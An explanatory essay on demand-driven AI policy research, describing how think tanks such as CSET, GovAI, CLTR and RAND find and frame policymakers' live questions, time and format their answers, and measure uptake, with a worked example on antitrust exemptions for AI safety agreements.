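# Demand-driven AI policy research: starting from policymakers' live questions

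## What demand-driven research is and why AI think tanks do it

Demand-driven research is policy research that takes its topic, scope and deadline from a question a decision-maker faces. It contrasts with research that starts from the researcher's curiosity or a gap in the academic literature. Several AI think tanks follow some version of this norm, though few follow it fully.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, did both demand-driven and researcher-led work in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The US government's AI Action Plan had assigned the Department of Labor to improve measurement of AI's effects on work, and GovAI researchers wrote about how the department could do it. That was a live question, meaning one whose answer could change a decision that an identifiable person or body is about to make. In the same year, Alan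 Chan of GovAI and his co-authors proposed "agent infrastructure", shared technical protocols that would, for instance, link an AI agent's actions to the person using it. They started from a gap they saw in existing tools, and their argument does not depend on a decision facing any particular agency.

The decision-makers are mostly people in government. Ministers choose among options and are accountable for their choice. Legislators amend bills and vote on them, relying on staff who do much of the reading and drafting. Civil servants turn a law or a ministerial promise into programmes and budgets, and regulators write and enforce rules. GovAI also considers AI companies users of its research, because companies writing their own safety policies ask its researchers for advice.

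Think tanks often give policymakers something other than a long report. For example, in a review of its first three years, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington listed about a dozen invitations to testify before Congress, advice that congressional offices had requested on defence and intelligence bills, formal answers to federal requests for information, and 357 translations of Chinese and Russian documents.

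### How far each organisation goes

Read literally, the definition requires the decision-maker to supply both the question and the deadline. The Centre for British Progress, a new think tank concerned with economic growth, comes close to this. According to the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics*, its staff see policymakers as customers, and ministers come to them with a challenge. RAND, a large American research organisation, meets the definition in much of its work through contracts under which a government sponsor pays for a study and sets its question.

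In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, the founding director of CSET, which began in 2019, said the centre would spend its first two years on AI partly because "demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". Policymakers had taken up AI over the previous four years, and think tanks had struggled to keep up. In *CSET*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Schneider quotes Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, as saying that every problem the centre takes on "is motivated by a policy-relevant problem". Murdick's examples included where to invest, which experts to talk to and where the United States is falling behind. These are ongoing concerns for the whole government that have no deadline and belong to no single official, so his rule is looser than the definition above.

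CSET's three-year review similarly describes its products as speaking to "pressing policy questions and open decisions", and Murdick uses it to thank policymakers for questions that helped the staff choose problems. The review also credits the success of CSET's semiconductor research partly to its experts' freedom to choose topics whose importance few people had yet recognised. In 2025 Helen Toner, by then interim executive director, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that CSET's people are not academics and are "very focused on what is going to be relevant and useful for policymakers". On her appointment, she likewise described CSET's mission as "practically useful analysis". However, usefulness is a standard for the finished product, and a researcher can meet it on a topic she chose herself.

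CSET also differs from a contractor in that it takes no money from governments or companies. Murdick explained that philanthropic funding, most of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lets staff show officials the bigger picture instead of answering only the question someone has paid for. He said there is a firewall with the funder too, so the funder has no editorial control.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), based in Whitehall among the British ministries, also exists to support policymakers, but for nearly the opposite reason to CSET. In 2019 Matheny saw officials asking about AI and getting too few answers. CLTR traces its founding to the way immediate political business keeps distracting officials from long-term problems: "Prioritising the urgent over the important is a permanent feature of modern government." Its staff offer government "extra hands" and practical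 steps, but CLTR chose its subject, extreme risks from AI and biology, by judging for itself what government neglects. Even so, the work often supports something government is already doing. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a recommendation to donors from around 2023, credits CLTR with helping the Cabinet Office refresh the national biosecurity strategy and with advising on the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy.

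GovAI sits further towards the self-directed end. When GovAI announced its policy team, the team's head, Markus Anderljung, listed six approaches it would try:

- reasoning backwards from a good outcome, such as an effective international treaty, to the policies that might produce it;
- working out how to prepare for a particular event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme;
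- formulating and judging intermediate goals, such as outside scrutiny of the most powerful models;
- analysing what governments or companies could do with a specific lever, a lever being something a decision-maker has the power to do;
- evaluating recommendations already in circulation, such as admitting more skilled immigrants;
- giving concrete advice to decision-makers, for example on the design of the US National AI Research Resource.

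Only the last of these requires a decision-maker who already has a question. Anderljung expected the team to spend some time on advice and advocacy but to "lean heavily on other actors" for both.

In 2025 and 2026, CLTR and GovAI both began to describe their work more in terms of what its users need, but neither endorsed the demand-driven norm outright. In a June 2026 job advertisement, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, CLTR says it offers governments and institutions "targeted, evidence-based advice". In GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the director, Ben Garfinkel, described its mission as helping institutions make better decisions about AI, and the report presents new work on several topics as a response to growing demand for policy-relevant research. A year later he reported more requests for expert input from governments and companies, and GovAI planned to tailor more of its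 research to American policymakers. But participants in its three-month fellowships still choose their own projects, and the job description in GovAI's *Research Fellow* lists defining a research agenda alongside informing policymakers on pressing issues.

### Why start from the user's question

People who defend the norm usually begin with policymakers' lack of time. As a government official, Matheny decided which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against. He usually had less analysis than he wanted because the deadline was close, the right expertise was out of reach, or technologists and analysts did not work near each other. Melissa Flagg, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence who later became a fellow at CSET, recalled in its three-year review that she could not learn the state of the art across emerging technologies "quickly enough to be useful"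 while she was at the Pentagon. Garfinkel calls expertise and staffing inside key institutions "uncomfortably scarce".

All this is a good reason to have outside analysts, but a weaker reason to let officials pick the topics, because someone too busy to read about a problem may also be too busy to ask about it. CLTR's account of its founding is based on this concern. A think tank that answered only the questions it received would also miss whatever officials had overlooked.

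Feasibility matters when choosing a research question. Murdick had worked in places with gifted scientists who built impressive models of data but lacked a sense of the policymaker's position: "What levers do they actually have?" A researcher who does not know which agency has which power can spend a year on a recommendation that nobody can carry out. Starting from an official's question reduces that risk, since the question usually comes with information about the powers, the budget and the options already rejected. But Garfinkel observes that decision-makers often lack a full picture of their options and the trade-offs. Officials tend to know what the law and the minister will allow, while researchers tend to know what an option would do, and a good question needs some of both kinds of knowledge.

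Another reason for demand-driven research is that a policy paper changes no policy if nobody uses it. Murdick illustrated this with what he admitted was a caricature of a Pentagon programme manager. Before a programme starts, the manager wants to hear everything an analyst knows about threats. Once it is running, the manager sees an analyst who shows that it will fail against those threats as an enemy, because the finding means delay, overspending and perhaps a lost promotion. Even if the evidence is the same, the manager is a willing reader only before the programme starts. This reasoning holds for research meant to affect a particular decision, but less well for research in general, which people may first use years after publication.

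Officials also constantly need detail, because politicians announce ideas before anyone has worked out the details. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, floated a "CERN for AI", a joint research centre modelled on the European physics laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published an institutional blueprint for one in January 2025, its second report on the idea, according to CFG's *Annual Report 2025*. The European Union's AI Act likewise left open how companies should meet their duties, and Anderljung served as a vice-chair in drawing up the code of practice that explains how to do so for the most capable general-purpose models. This kind of work seldom appeals to academic journals, so officials have to get it elsewhere.

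### What one official found useful

Jed Kolko saw that need during his two years as Under Secretary for Economic Affairs at the US Department of Commerce. An economist who had spent most of his career in companies and think tanks, he led a research team there that advised the Secretary and the department's bureaus. Most academic research did not help him run programmes. In *The economic research policymakers actually need*, he argues that this is because journal editors and tenure committees reward new theoretical or empirical contributions, and because papers are written for readers who already know the literature. The research that did help came more often from regional Federal Reserve banks, non-partisan think tanks, companies, and academics secure enough to put policy first. He sorts that research into three kinds.

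*New measures of the economy* were valuable "as ingredients rather than as recipes or finished meals". An April 2020 analysis of which jobs people could do from home shaped early thinking about remote work. Job postings on Indeed, his former employer, showed hiring sooner and in finer detail than official statistics. It mattered that the researchers let others download the data and that most kept updating it.

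*Broad overviews* saved his staff, who had too many subjects to cover, from reading dozens of articles on each. He singles out a paper by Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney on the long fall in American employment before the pandemic. The paper compared the effects of competing causes, including Chinese imports and robots, on a common scale and noted which other explanations nobody could yet quantify.

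*Analyses that quantify or simulate a policy decision* came closest to Kolko's daily work. Congress had stated a goal and set a budget, and the department had to find the most effective way to spend it. The labour economist Tim Bartik found that cleaning up contaminated land cost much less per job created than job training, which in turn cost much less than tax breaks or grants to businesses. Another study estimated that eight new semiconductor plants would need at least 3,500 foreign-born workers. Kolko expected many of the assumptions behind such figures to prove wrong, but still found it "invaluable to have a starting estimate" and a framework showing how other assumptions would change it. Accepting uncertain assumptions also leaves room for abuse. A reader who works in transport economics commented under the article that analysts in that field routinely adjust forecasts and assumptions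 until a client's scheme looks good.

Few of Kolko's examples are demand-driven in the strict sense. Rent data and a history of industrial policy became useful to the Commerce Department without anyone there having to ask for them. The clearest exceptions are three rankings of American cities as possible "tech hubs", produced because the department was about to designate 31 places for investment. The rankings disagreed about the winner, but Kolko valued the work of turning vague criteria into measurable ones and finding the data. His testimony therefore supports writing for a user more strongly than it supports waiting for the user's request.

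It is also the testimony of one official, who speaks only for the policy areas he worked on, and it carries over to AI unevenly. New measures carry over best. In 2019, a claim that China was spending $70 billion a year on AI research was circulating in Washington. CSET analysts concluded that the figure was probably about ten times too high, and the White House later cited their work. Cost comparisons are also possible. In 2025, Amelia Michael of GovAI estimated the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, where American companies were increasingly looking to build. The totals were similar, which suggests that something other than an intrinsic cost advantage was attracting the companies.

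Overviews of AI are harder to write. The Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank on international economics, could review fifty years of industrial policy for officials like Kolko, but analysts of advanced AI have only a few years of fast-changing systems to study. Garfinkel's examples of questions still in dispute at the start of 2026 are basic, such as how much AI was raising productivity and how American and Chinese companies compared.

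Simulating decisions is harder in AI policy, where the goal may be disputed and the estimates very uncertain. Bartik could rank policies because everyone accepted jobs as the goal and dollars as the cost. Toner told 80,000 Hours that there has been very little agreement about what American controls on chip exports to China are for: officials first spoke of military uses and human rights abuses, then of keeping China from building very advanced AI, and later of American market share. An analyst asked whether the controls work would have to decide which of these to measure. Even when the goal is clear, the estimates can be very uncertain. Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated that if AI made ten percentage points more science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker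 might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty. Kolko wanted starting estimates of this sort, but this one is harder to check than a forecast of semiconductor workers, which the Commerce Department could compare with the plants' payrolls within a few years. With a yearly risk of 1%, decades could pass without an event to test the estimate.

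## Finding a decision-maker's question and making it researchable

Kolko knew what he needed because he ran the programmes. Researchers outside government have to find out what officials need before starting work. They usually collect possible questions first, then choose a reader and test the idea on people like that reader, check that a decision depends on the answer, and break the question into parts that evidence can settle.

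### Where live questions come from

Talking to officials is the most direct way to learn their questions, since they seldom publish their current concerns. Career civil servants are especially worth talking to. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny, who by then ran RAND, told Schneider that civil servants ask most of the questions RAND receives and may have spent 20 years on the same hard problems. They also stay when administrations change, so their questions are more likely than a political appointee's to outlast an election.

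A researcher without such contacts can start from published lists. British government departments publish Areas of Research Interest, which list the questions they want outside researchers to help answer. A 2018 law requires large American agencies to publish "learning agendas", multi-year plans that list the questions they want evidence on. An entry in either may omit the decision that the answer would affect, so the researcher still has to ask the department or agency who wants to know, and why.

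A call for evidence comes closer to a live question, because an identifiable body is asking and usually sets a closing date. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce American antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition. In February 2026 they asked the public how they should advise companies that collaborate with competitors, having withdrawn their old guidelines on the subject in December 2024. One of their questions was "What new technologies and business models would benefit from additional guidance", and their examples included algorithmic pricing and data sharing.

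The wording was broad enough for think tanks to raise AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market research and advocacy group, used its reply to ask for guidance on how AI companies may work together on safety and security. RAND asked for guidance in the same area, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

### Choosing a reader and testing the idea

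"Policymakers" is too vague a description of a reader. It is better to name an office, such as the team drafting a particular set of guidelines or the committee staff handling a particular bill, and if possible a person in it. A researcher who skips this step can spend months on a fifty-page paper that wouldn't change what anyone does.

A researcher can test a project early by writing a one- or two-page outline, with the reason for the project and her current thinking, and sending it to about ten people. Some should know the subject well enough to find mistakes, and others should resemble the intended reader. It helps to tell them what sort of comment she wants, such as whether the project is worth doing or whether the argument is right. New researchers often put this off because they fear a senior person will think badly of a rough draft. They can begin with less senior people and ask them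 for introductions.

A researcher may reasonably spend half of a project's time talking to people. Early conversations reveal the decision-maker's constraints, later ones correct the researcher's ideas, and the final ones help get the work used. But the people who reply to her emails often already share her concerns, so ten friendly replies can make an idea look more wanted than it is. At least one of the ten should be someone likely to disagree.

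### Checking that the question is live

An official may find a topic interesting without being able to do anything about it. Researchers can check for this with three questions that Murdick put to Schneider: his question about policymakers' levers, "What are they actually able to make decisions about?" and "What are they actually able to use as information?"

The questions overlap, but each can rule out a project that passes the others. An agency may have the legal power to issue a rule but have to leave the decision to a minister. Or it may be free to decide but unable to use a statistical model because its lawyers could not defend it in court.

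Murdick's example is Saif Khan's work on semiconductors at CSET. Khan looked for choke points in China's efforts to make advanced chips and settled on manufacturing equipment, because only democratic countries could make it, which gave their governments leverage. Policymakers rolled their eyes at lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, but Khan, a former patent attorney, learned what they could use. CSET gave him several years for the work. The study could pass Murdick's checks without anyone in government asking for it, so the checks test whether an answer would be usable more than whether anyone wants it now. A researcher who needs a live question also has to ask when the official will decide.

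### When the question is badly put

Policy questions usually contain the word "should", and evidence alone cannot answer them because the answers also depend on what people value. Research can establish what an option would cost, what the law allows, who would gain or lose, and what happened when someone tried it before. So the researcher identifies the facts the decision depends on and writes a research question for each. For example, a team could spend months on "What should we do about open-source AI?" without producing anything, but it could answer "Which safeguards still work after a user downloads and retrains a model?" by running tests.

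Sometimes the policy question is flawed. It may assume a power that the official does not have, or offer two options when there are three. RAND's researchers tell a sponsor when they think a different question matters more. Matheny said that the sponsor owns the question because it pays for the research, but "We own the results." In 2023 he estimated that RAND persuades the sponsor to accept a better framing "maybe a third of the time".

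That is a rough figure from the head of the organisation, but it suggests that a researcher should expect to lose most of these arguments. She can still answer the question as asked, tell the sponsor what the answer leaves out, and add a page on the question she would have preferred.

Matheny tries to make questions more general, following President Eisenhower's advice to make a big problem bigger. Solving a whole class of problems can save work later and keeps people from taking mental shortcuts. However, a bigger question takes longer to answer and may go beyond the powers of the official who asked. It is often safer to think about the problem broadly and then choose a narrow part of it to study.

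War games are another way to correct a question. Officials play through a crisis and see how well their plans work. Andrew Marshall, one of RAND's best-known early strategists, told Matheny that war games were RAND's most important contribution to method because they made decision-makers realise their assumptions were unrealistic. An official who has watched her plan fail may be easier to persuade that she asked the wrong question.

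### How the person asking can bias or stall the work

The main objection to this approach is that whoever sets the question has power over the answer. A ministry that asks how to carry out its scheme most cheaply will not learn that the scheme is a bad idea. RAND's ownership of its results does not solve this, because a study can be accurate in every finding and still leave out the alternative that would have embarrassed the sponsor.

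A request for research can also be a way to avoid deciding. American tobacco companies answered early evidence that smoking causes cancer by promising and funding more research, which helped them put off regulation for decades. Unintended delay can also do harm. Five months after the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for comments, they were still revising their guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime companies had no current guidelines to consult. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that such uncertainty does harm mostly by preventing collaborations.

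To guard against stalling, the researcher can ask the official, before starting, which finding would change the decision and when she will make it. If she cannot name either, the question is probably not live. The researcher can also promise a provisional answer by a fixed date, so that "more research is needed" does not become the whole conclusion.

Protection against bias depends more on who pays. CSET refuses government and corporate money, so no agency or company can pay for a question that suits it. But this left the centre dependent on Open Philanthropy, whose grants Schneider put at more than $10 million a year. The firewall that Murdick described also kept the funder out of hiring. Schneider was not fully convinced, because the relationship is different "when there's only one person writing the check". The Brookings Institution and similar think tanks depend less on a single funder,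 but he thought they would struggle to raise money for something as unusual as CSET's Map of Science, which sorts about 240 million research articles into clusters by the problem they address.

His doubt seems right. Even if a firewall keeps a donor from influencing a report, the staff can still wonder what the donor will want to fund next. The risk of donor influence is greatest in the choice of subjects, since a donor worried about AI catastrophes will tend to support people who study them.

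RAND has the opposite weakness, because each sponsor sets the question for the study it buys. But a sponsor displeased by one study controls only part of RAND's revenue, which was over $350 million in 2023. Most RAND researchers also choose which projects to join, and foundation grants pay for some work that no agency has requested.

So neither model is safer for every subject. An agency's critics will more readily trust a study of its mistakes if the agency did not pay for it. In a dispute over how much weight to give catastrophic risk, an organisation with many sponsors has an advantage over one whose main donor already holds a strong view. In either case, publishing the original question next to the revised one, with the funder's name, lets readers see what the study left out.

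### A worked example: antitrust law and AI safety agreements

The following project is illustrative. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow development together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

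Suppose an official then asks: should regulators exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law, or only issue guidance?

*Correcting the question.* Regulators can issue guidance and choose whom to sue, but a general exemption has to come from Congress. The question also omits a middle option. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An existing law on joint research guarantees this more lenient test to the ventures it covers and spares them triple damages. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, but Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, as *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes. A better policy question is, "What is the smallest legal change that would allow the safety agreements Congress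 wants?"

*The decision-maker.* The House Judiciary Committee is a suitable reader because it has a bill on the subject, the U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. Unless it passes, the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so a researcher starting in December 2026 would be writing for whoever reintroduces it. The project could instead have addressed the narrow antitrust exemption that senators had sought to add to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but it would then have had different readers and a different deadline.

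*Levers.* The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill, send it to the full House or drop it, and it can press the agencies to publish guidance. It cannot decide the subscribers' lawsuit or make the president sign anything, and administration officials dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A comparison of what each option would permit would be more useful to the committee's lawyers than an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

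*Research questions.* The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, helps to locate the disagreements. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a protection for the public. These are short opinions, so they are more useful for choosing questions than for answering them. Four questions would cover most of the dispute:

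- Which safety agreements have companies avoided because of antitrust law, and not for other reasons?
- Which of those would guidance make possible, and which need a new law?
- When Congress exempted the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2015, did companies share more, and did any abuse the exemption?
- Would the bill's safeguards catch companies that used safety as a cover for protecting their market share?

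The question about avoided agreements is the hardest, because an agreement that nobody made leaves few records. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had discussed how to detect rivals copying their models but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage companies from cooperating. A researcher could show company lawyers several sample agreements and ask which they would approve under present law, under guidance and under the bill. Companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate their fears, so she should also show the samples to lawyers who have left the industry.

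Legal analysis can answer much of the question about guidance. The table gives a first draft, drawn from Felstead and Just Security.

| Agreement | Present law | Agency guidance | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about security risks | Some sharing is probably lawful, but companies are cautious | Would reduce fear of federal enforcement | Would protect sharing about the risks it lists |
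| Testing each other's models | Companies have done it with public models; unreleased ones are less certain | Would reduce fear of federal enforcement | Would probably protect tests aimed at the listed risks |
| Delaying a model together | Courts might treat it as an illegal limit on output | Would give limited comfort, because safety arguments fare badly in court | Would protect it if companies notify the Department of Justice first |

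In every row, guidance is also limited because it does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, so even a favorable FTC statement would not have prevented it.

For the cybersecurity exemption, the researcher would compare how much information companies shared before the agencies issued guidance in April 2014, between that guidance and the December 2015 law, and after the law. According to Just Security's article, the law greatly improved certainty. But the article's authors drafted an earlier proposal for an AI exemption and advised the present bill's sponsors, so their assessment needs an independent check.

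The bill's safeguards need a close reading because two accounts describe one of them differently. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), they would also have to notify the Department of Justice before "any coordinated action". Just Security mentions that duty only for coordinated delays. If it applies only to delays, companies could exchange sensitive information without telling the government, which matters to anyone worried about abuse.

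Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His reason was that regulation can keep out new competitors. Google's support for the bill does not prove these critics right, but the researcher should also ask smaller companies what they expect from it.

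The project would leave out whether AI development should slow down, whether the subscribers should win, and how other countries' competition laws would apply. It would also leave out a company's decision to slow down on its own, which even the plaintiffs do not object to, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Direct regulation of AI is harder to leave out, because one of the Chamber's experts thought it a better policy than any exemption. But including it would make a study of a few months much larger. The researcher could exclude it and tell the committee that her comparison assumes no new AI regulation. The committee should know this because a law requiring every company to wait would remove much of the need for them to agree on a delay.

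## Delivering the answer in time and in a usable form

The antitrust comparison would be much more useful to the House Judiciary Committee while its members are still deciding what the next bill should say than after they have voted on the text. A policy window is the period when a decision is open and new analysis can still affect it.

The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. In his model, a window opens when three things that usually develop separately come together: people see a problem as urgent, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a reason to act. Researchers have most control over the proposal, and they usually have to start work on it before the window opens, because the window may stay open for only a few weeks.

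### Too early and too late

Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy research team at OpenAI, finds many AI policy papers unhelpful because of their timing. Some come too early and are too abstract for any particular actor to use in a decision. Others are specific enough but come after the chance to influence the decision has passed. A month's delay can reduce a paper's value, and so can a similar paper that comes out first.

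Avoiding one error makes the other more likely. A researcher who waits until she knows exactly what an official needs may have no time left to research it. Brundage connects this to Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a new technology is easy to change before people understand its effects but hard to change by the time they do.

People inside companies and governments can often tell when a window is about to open. Outsiders can partly compensate by trying new AI systems themselves and by writing blog posts and other informal pieces, which are quicker to produce. Some windows have public dates, such as the end of a consultation or the expiry of a law, but an accident can open one without warning.

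### Preparing before anyone asks

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the risks of dealing with China. In 2019 it invited Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, to a hearing on Chinese technology. The commission sent her questions in advance, which closely matched what her colleagues were already studying. She told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, that she looked through CSET's first and second drafts, "just cribbing all of their answers".

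CSET published its first papers that September, so the drafts had helped a government body before the public could read them. Toner also used the hearing to discourage the commissioners from thinking of AI as something like a rocket, which a country can keep within its borders, because researchers share most advances in AI openly.

The match was partly predictable, since the commission's mandate was public and Washington was already worried about Chinese AI. It is still only one success, and Toner did not say how many drafts went unused. Building up a stock of drafts is easier for CSET, whose donors pay for years of work in advance, than for a contractor who sells one study at a time.

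Prepared work on AI also goes out of date. A description of what the best models can do may be wrong within months, while an analysis of which agency has which legal power usually lasts longer. It makes sense to prepare the legal analysis early and add the technical facts just before delivery.

### Choosing the product

A briefing is the fastest way to deliver an answer, and the official can ask about whatever the researcher left out. CSET had given 200 briefings by May 2020, four months before it published its fiftieth piece of analysis. But a briefing requires access to the official, and it gives her nothing to forward to a colleague.

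A memo of one or two pages is easy to forward but has little room for methods or objections. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports that most state policymakers say they are more likely to skim than to read a full report, and it recommends making one main point and putting it first.

A long report has more room than a memo. Few ministers will read it, but their staff may check the memo against it, and so may experts who disagree. Writing it also prepares the researcher for follow-up questions. The report can come out after the memo, as long as the analysis behind the memo is already finished.

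A dataset is best when officials will have many questions the researcher cannot predict, but it takes a lot of work to build. CSET spent more than 40,000 hours organising and labelling data in its first three years. CSET also takes translation requests, which helps officials who want to read a Chinese plan for themselves.

The simplest way to choose the form of an answer is to ask the office what it wants. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an early pilot in which researchers worked with ten congressional offices on child and youth policy. The pilot produced 79 requests, including some for briefs, speakers and policy analysis.

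### Writing the bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, wrote its own model legislation. In 2025 one of its staff argued that more researchers should draft bills, regulations and contracts, because politicians are too busy to turn a general idea into law.

Drafting also exposes gaps in a proposal. People kept asking CAIP which department would run the new office in its bill. The group studied how the departments were organised, talked to employees of NIST, the federal standards agency, and found that NIST did not want an enforcement role. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. A review of academic papers would probably not have revealed NIST's preference.

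A useful bill can be three pages long, and Congress has its own lawyers to correct the wording. CAIP's author would also accept a white paper if it named the responsible office, the budget and the number of staff. "The government could require owners of AI chips to register them" is too vague, because someone else still has to work out who would collect the reports.

A list of eleven proposals that nobody had developed far enough included an antitrust waiver for talks on AI safety. The sponsors of the antitrust bill now before the House took advice from people who had already drafted a version. This is only one case, but it fits the argument.

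Drafting a bill also has drawbacks. A bill is of little use to an official still comparing options, and it can make a research group look like a campaigner. Lawmakers trust university research more than work from think tanks and advocacy groups, according to Scott and colleagues. US law also limits charities to spending a small part of their money on lobbying, although it lets them take a position in nonpartisan research that sets out the facts fully and fairly.

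CAIP's author also claimed that the field has too many researchers relative to advocates. Using public websites and LinkedIn, the author counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or about 3.6 to one. The author classified most people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. The count excluded government employees, technical safety researchers, professors without a link to a policy institute, and CAIP's own ten staff. Adjusting for the time researchers spend on advocacy lowered the ratio to nearly three to one.

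The author argued that research changes policy only when someone takes it to decision-makers, so another researcher adds little when few people do that work. The author compared the field to a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter.

One reader agreed that too few people do the direct work, but doubted the author's way of ranking research by its distance from a decision. Another thought the field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. This reader considered only four of the eleven proposals clearly good, and one of those four not urgent. The author replied that the field could have five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but shouldn't spend five or ten times as long on ideas as on drafting.

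The argument for drafting is stronger than the argument about staffing. The author did not publish the list behind the count, and had a stake in the conclusion because most large AI safety donors had refused to fund CAIP. The staffing argument also depends on the assumption that almost any AI policy would be better than the present situation. If some proposals would do harm, the field needs researchers to find out which.

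### What experiments show

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment on which facts about a programme persuade American local officials to recommend it. The researchers emailed about 228,000 city and county employees, of whom 1,713 took part. Each participant saw four pairs of imaginary programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and chose which programme in each pair, if either, to recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the programmes and their evaluations to estimate the effect of each.

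| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
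| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

Published research often leaves out what these officials valued. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to code 15,995 documents and found that fewer than 12% mentioned political context and about 30% gave costs, while roughly 88% described the evaluation method. They warn that the model's coding may contain errors.

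A researcher can respond by putting the effect size, the cost and the practical obstacles on the first page, with any serious doubt stated next to the effect size. She should not expect the reader to discount weak evidence, because participants also rated programmes with large effects as better studied when the study was otherwise identical.

Officials were also over ten points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. These two measures can differ widely. In Righetti's estimate, epidemic risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which is an increase of 0.85 percentage points, or nearly 570%. Giving both yearly figures is fairer than giving either measure of the increase.

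The choices were imaginary, only 0.7% of the people contacted took part, and 2.5% of participants held elected office. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) measured real behaviour in a trial in the US Congress. The trial randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers either to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to a comparison group. Staff asked each office in the programme about its current priorities in child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers with relevant expertise. Comparison offices received publicly available research materials.

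After the programme, participating offices valued research for understanding issues 7% more than comparison offices did. The two groups did not differ in how much they valued it for deciding policy directly or for defending a position. In the six months after the programme began, 23% more of the participating offices introduced child and family bills that contained research language.

This is the closest test of the demand-driven approach, since it began with what each office wanted to know. But it combined relevance with personal contact and training for the researchers, so it cannot show which of these mattered. The outcome was also modest, because a bill could count for calling for a new study, and most bills never become law.

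Short written summaries can also have an effect. During the pandemic, Scott and colleagues sent 3,034 state legislators on health committees up to 75 emails each with brief research summaries, and sent none to another 1,016. Legislators who were sent the emails published 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. The researchers did not measure whether the emails changed how legislators voted.

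None of these experiments tested AI policy research. Child and family policy has decades of programme evaluations to draw on, but nobody has yet measured the effect of most proposed AI rules, so AI researchers will often lack the number that local officials cared about most.

### Judging uptake

Uptake, the use of research in an actual decision, law or rule, is hard to measure. In December 2020, Long, Green and colleagues wrote in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that the tools for measuring it were still emerging. They tried a new survey on 80 congressional staff.

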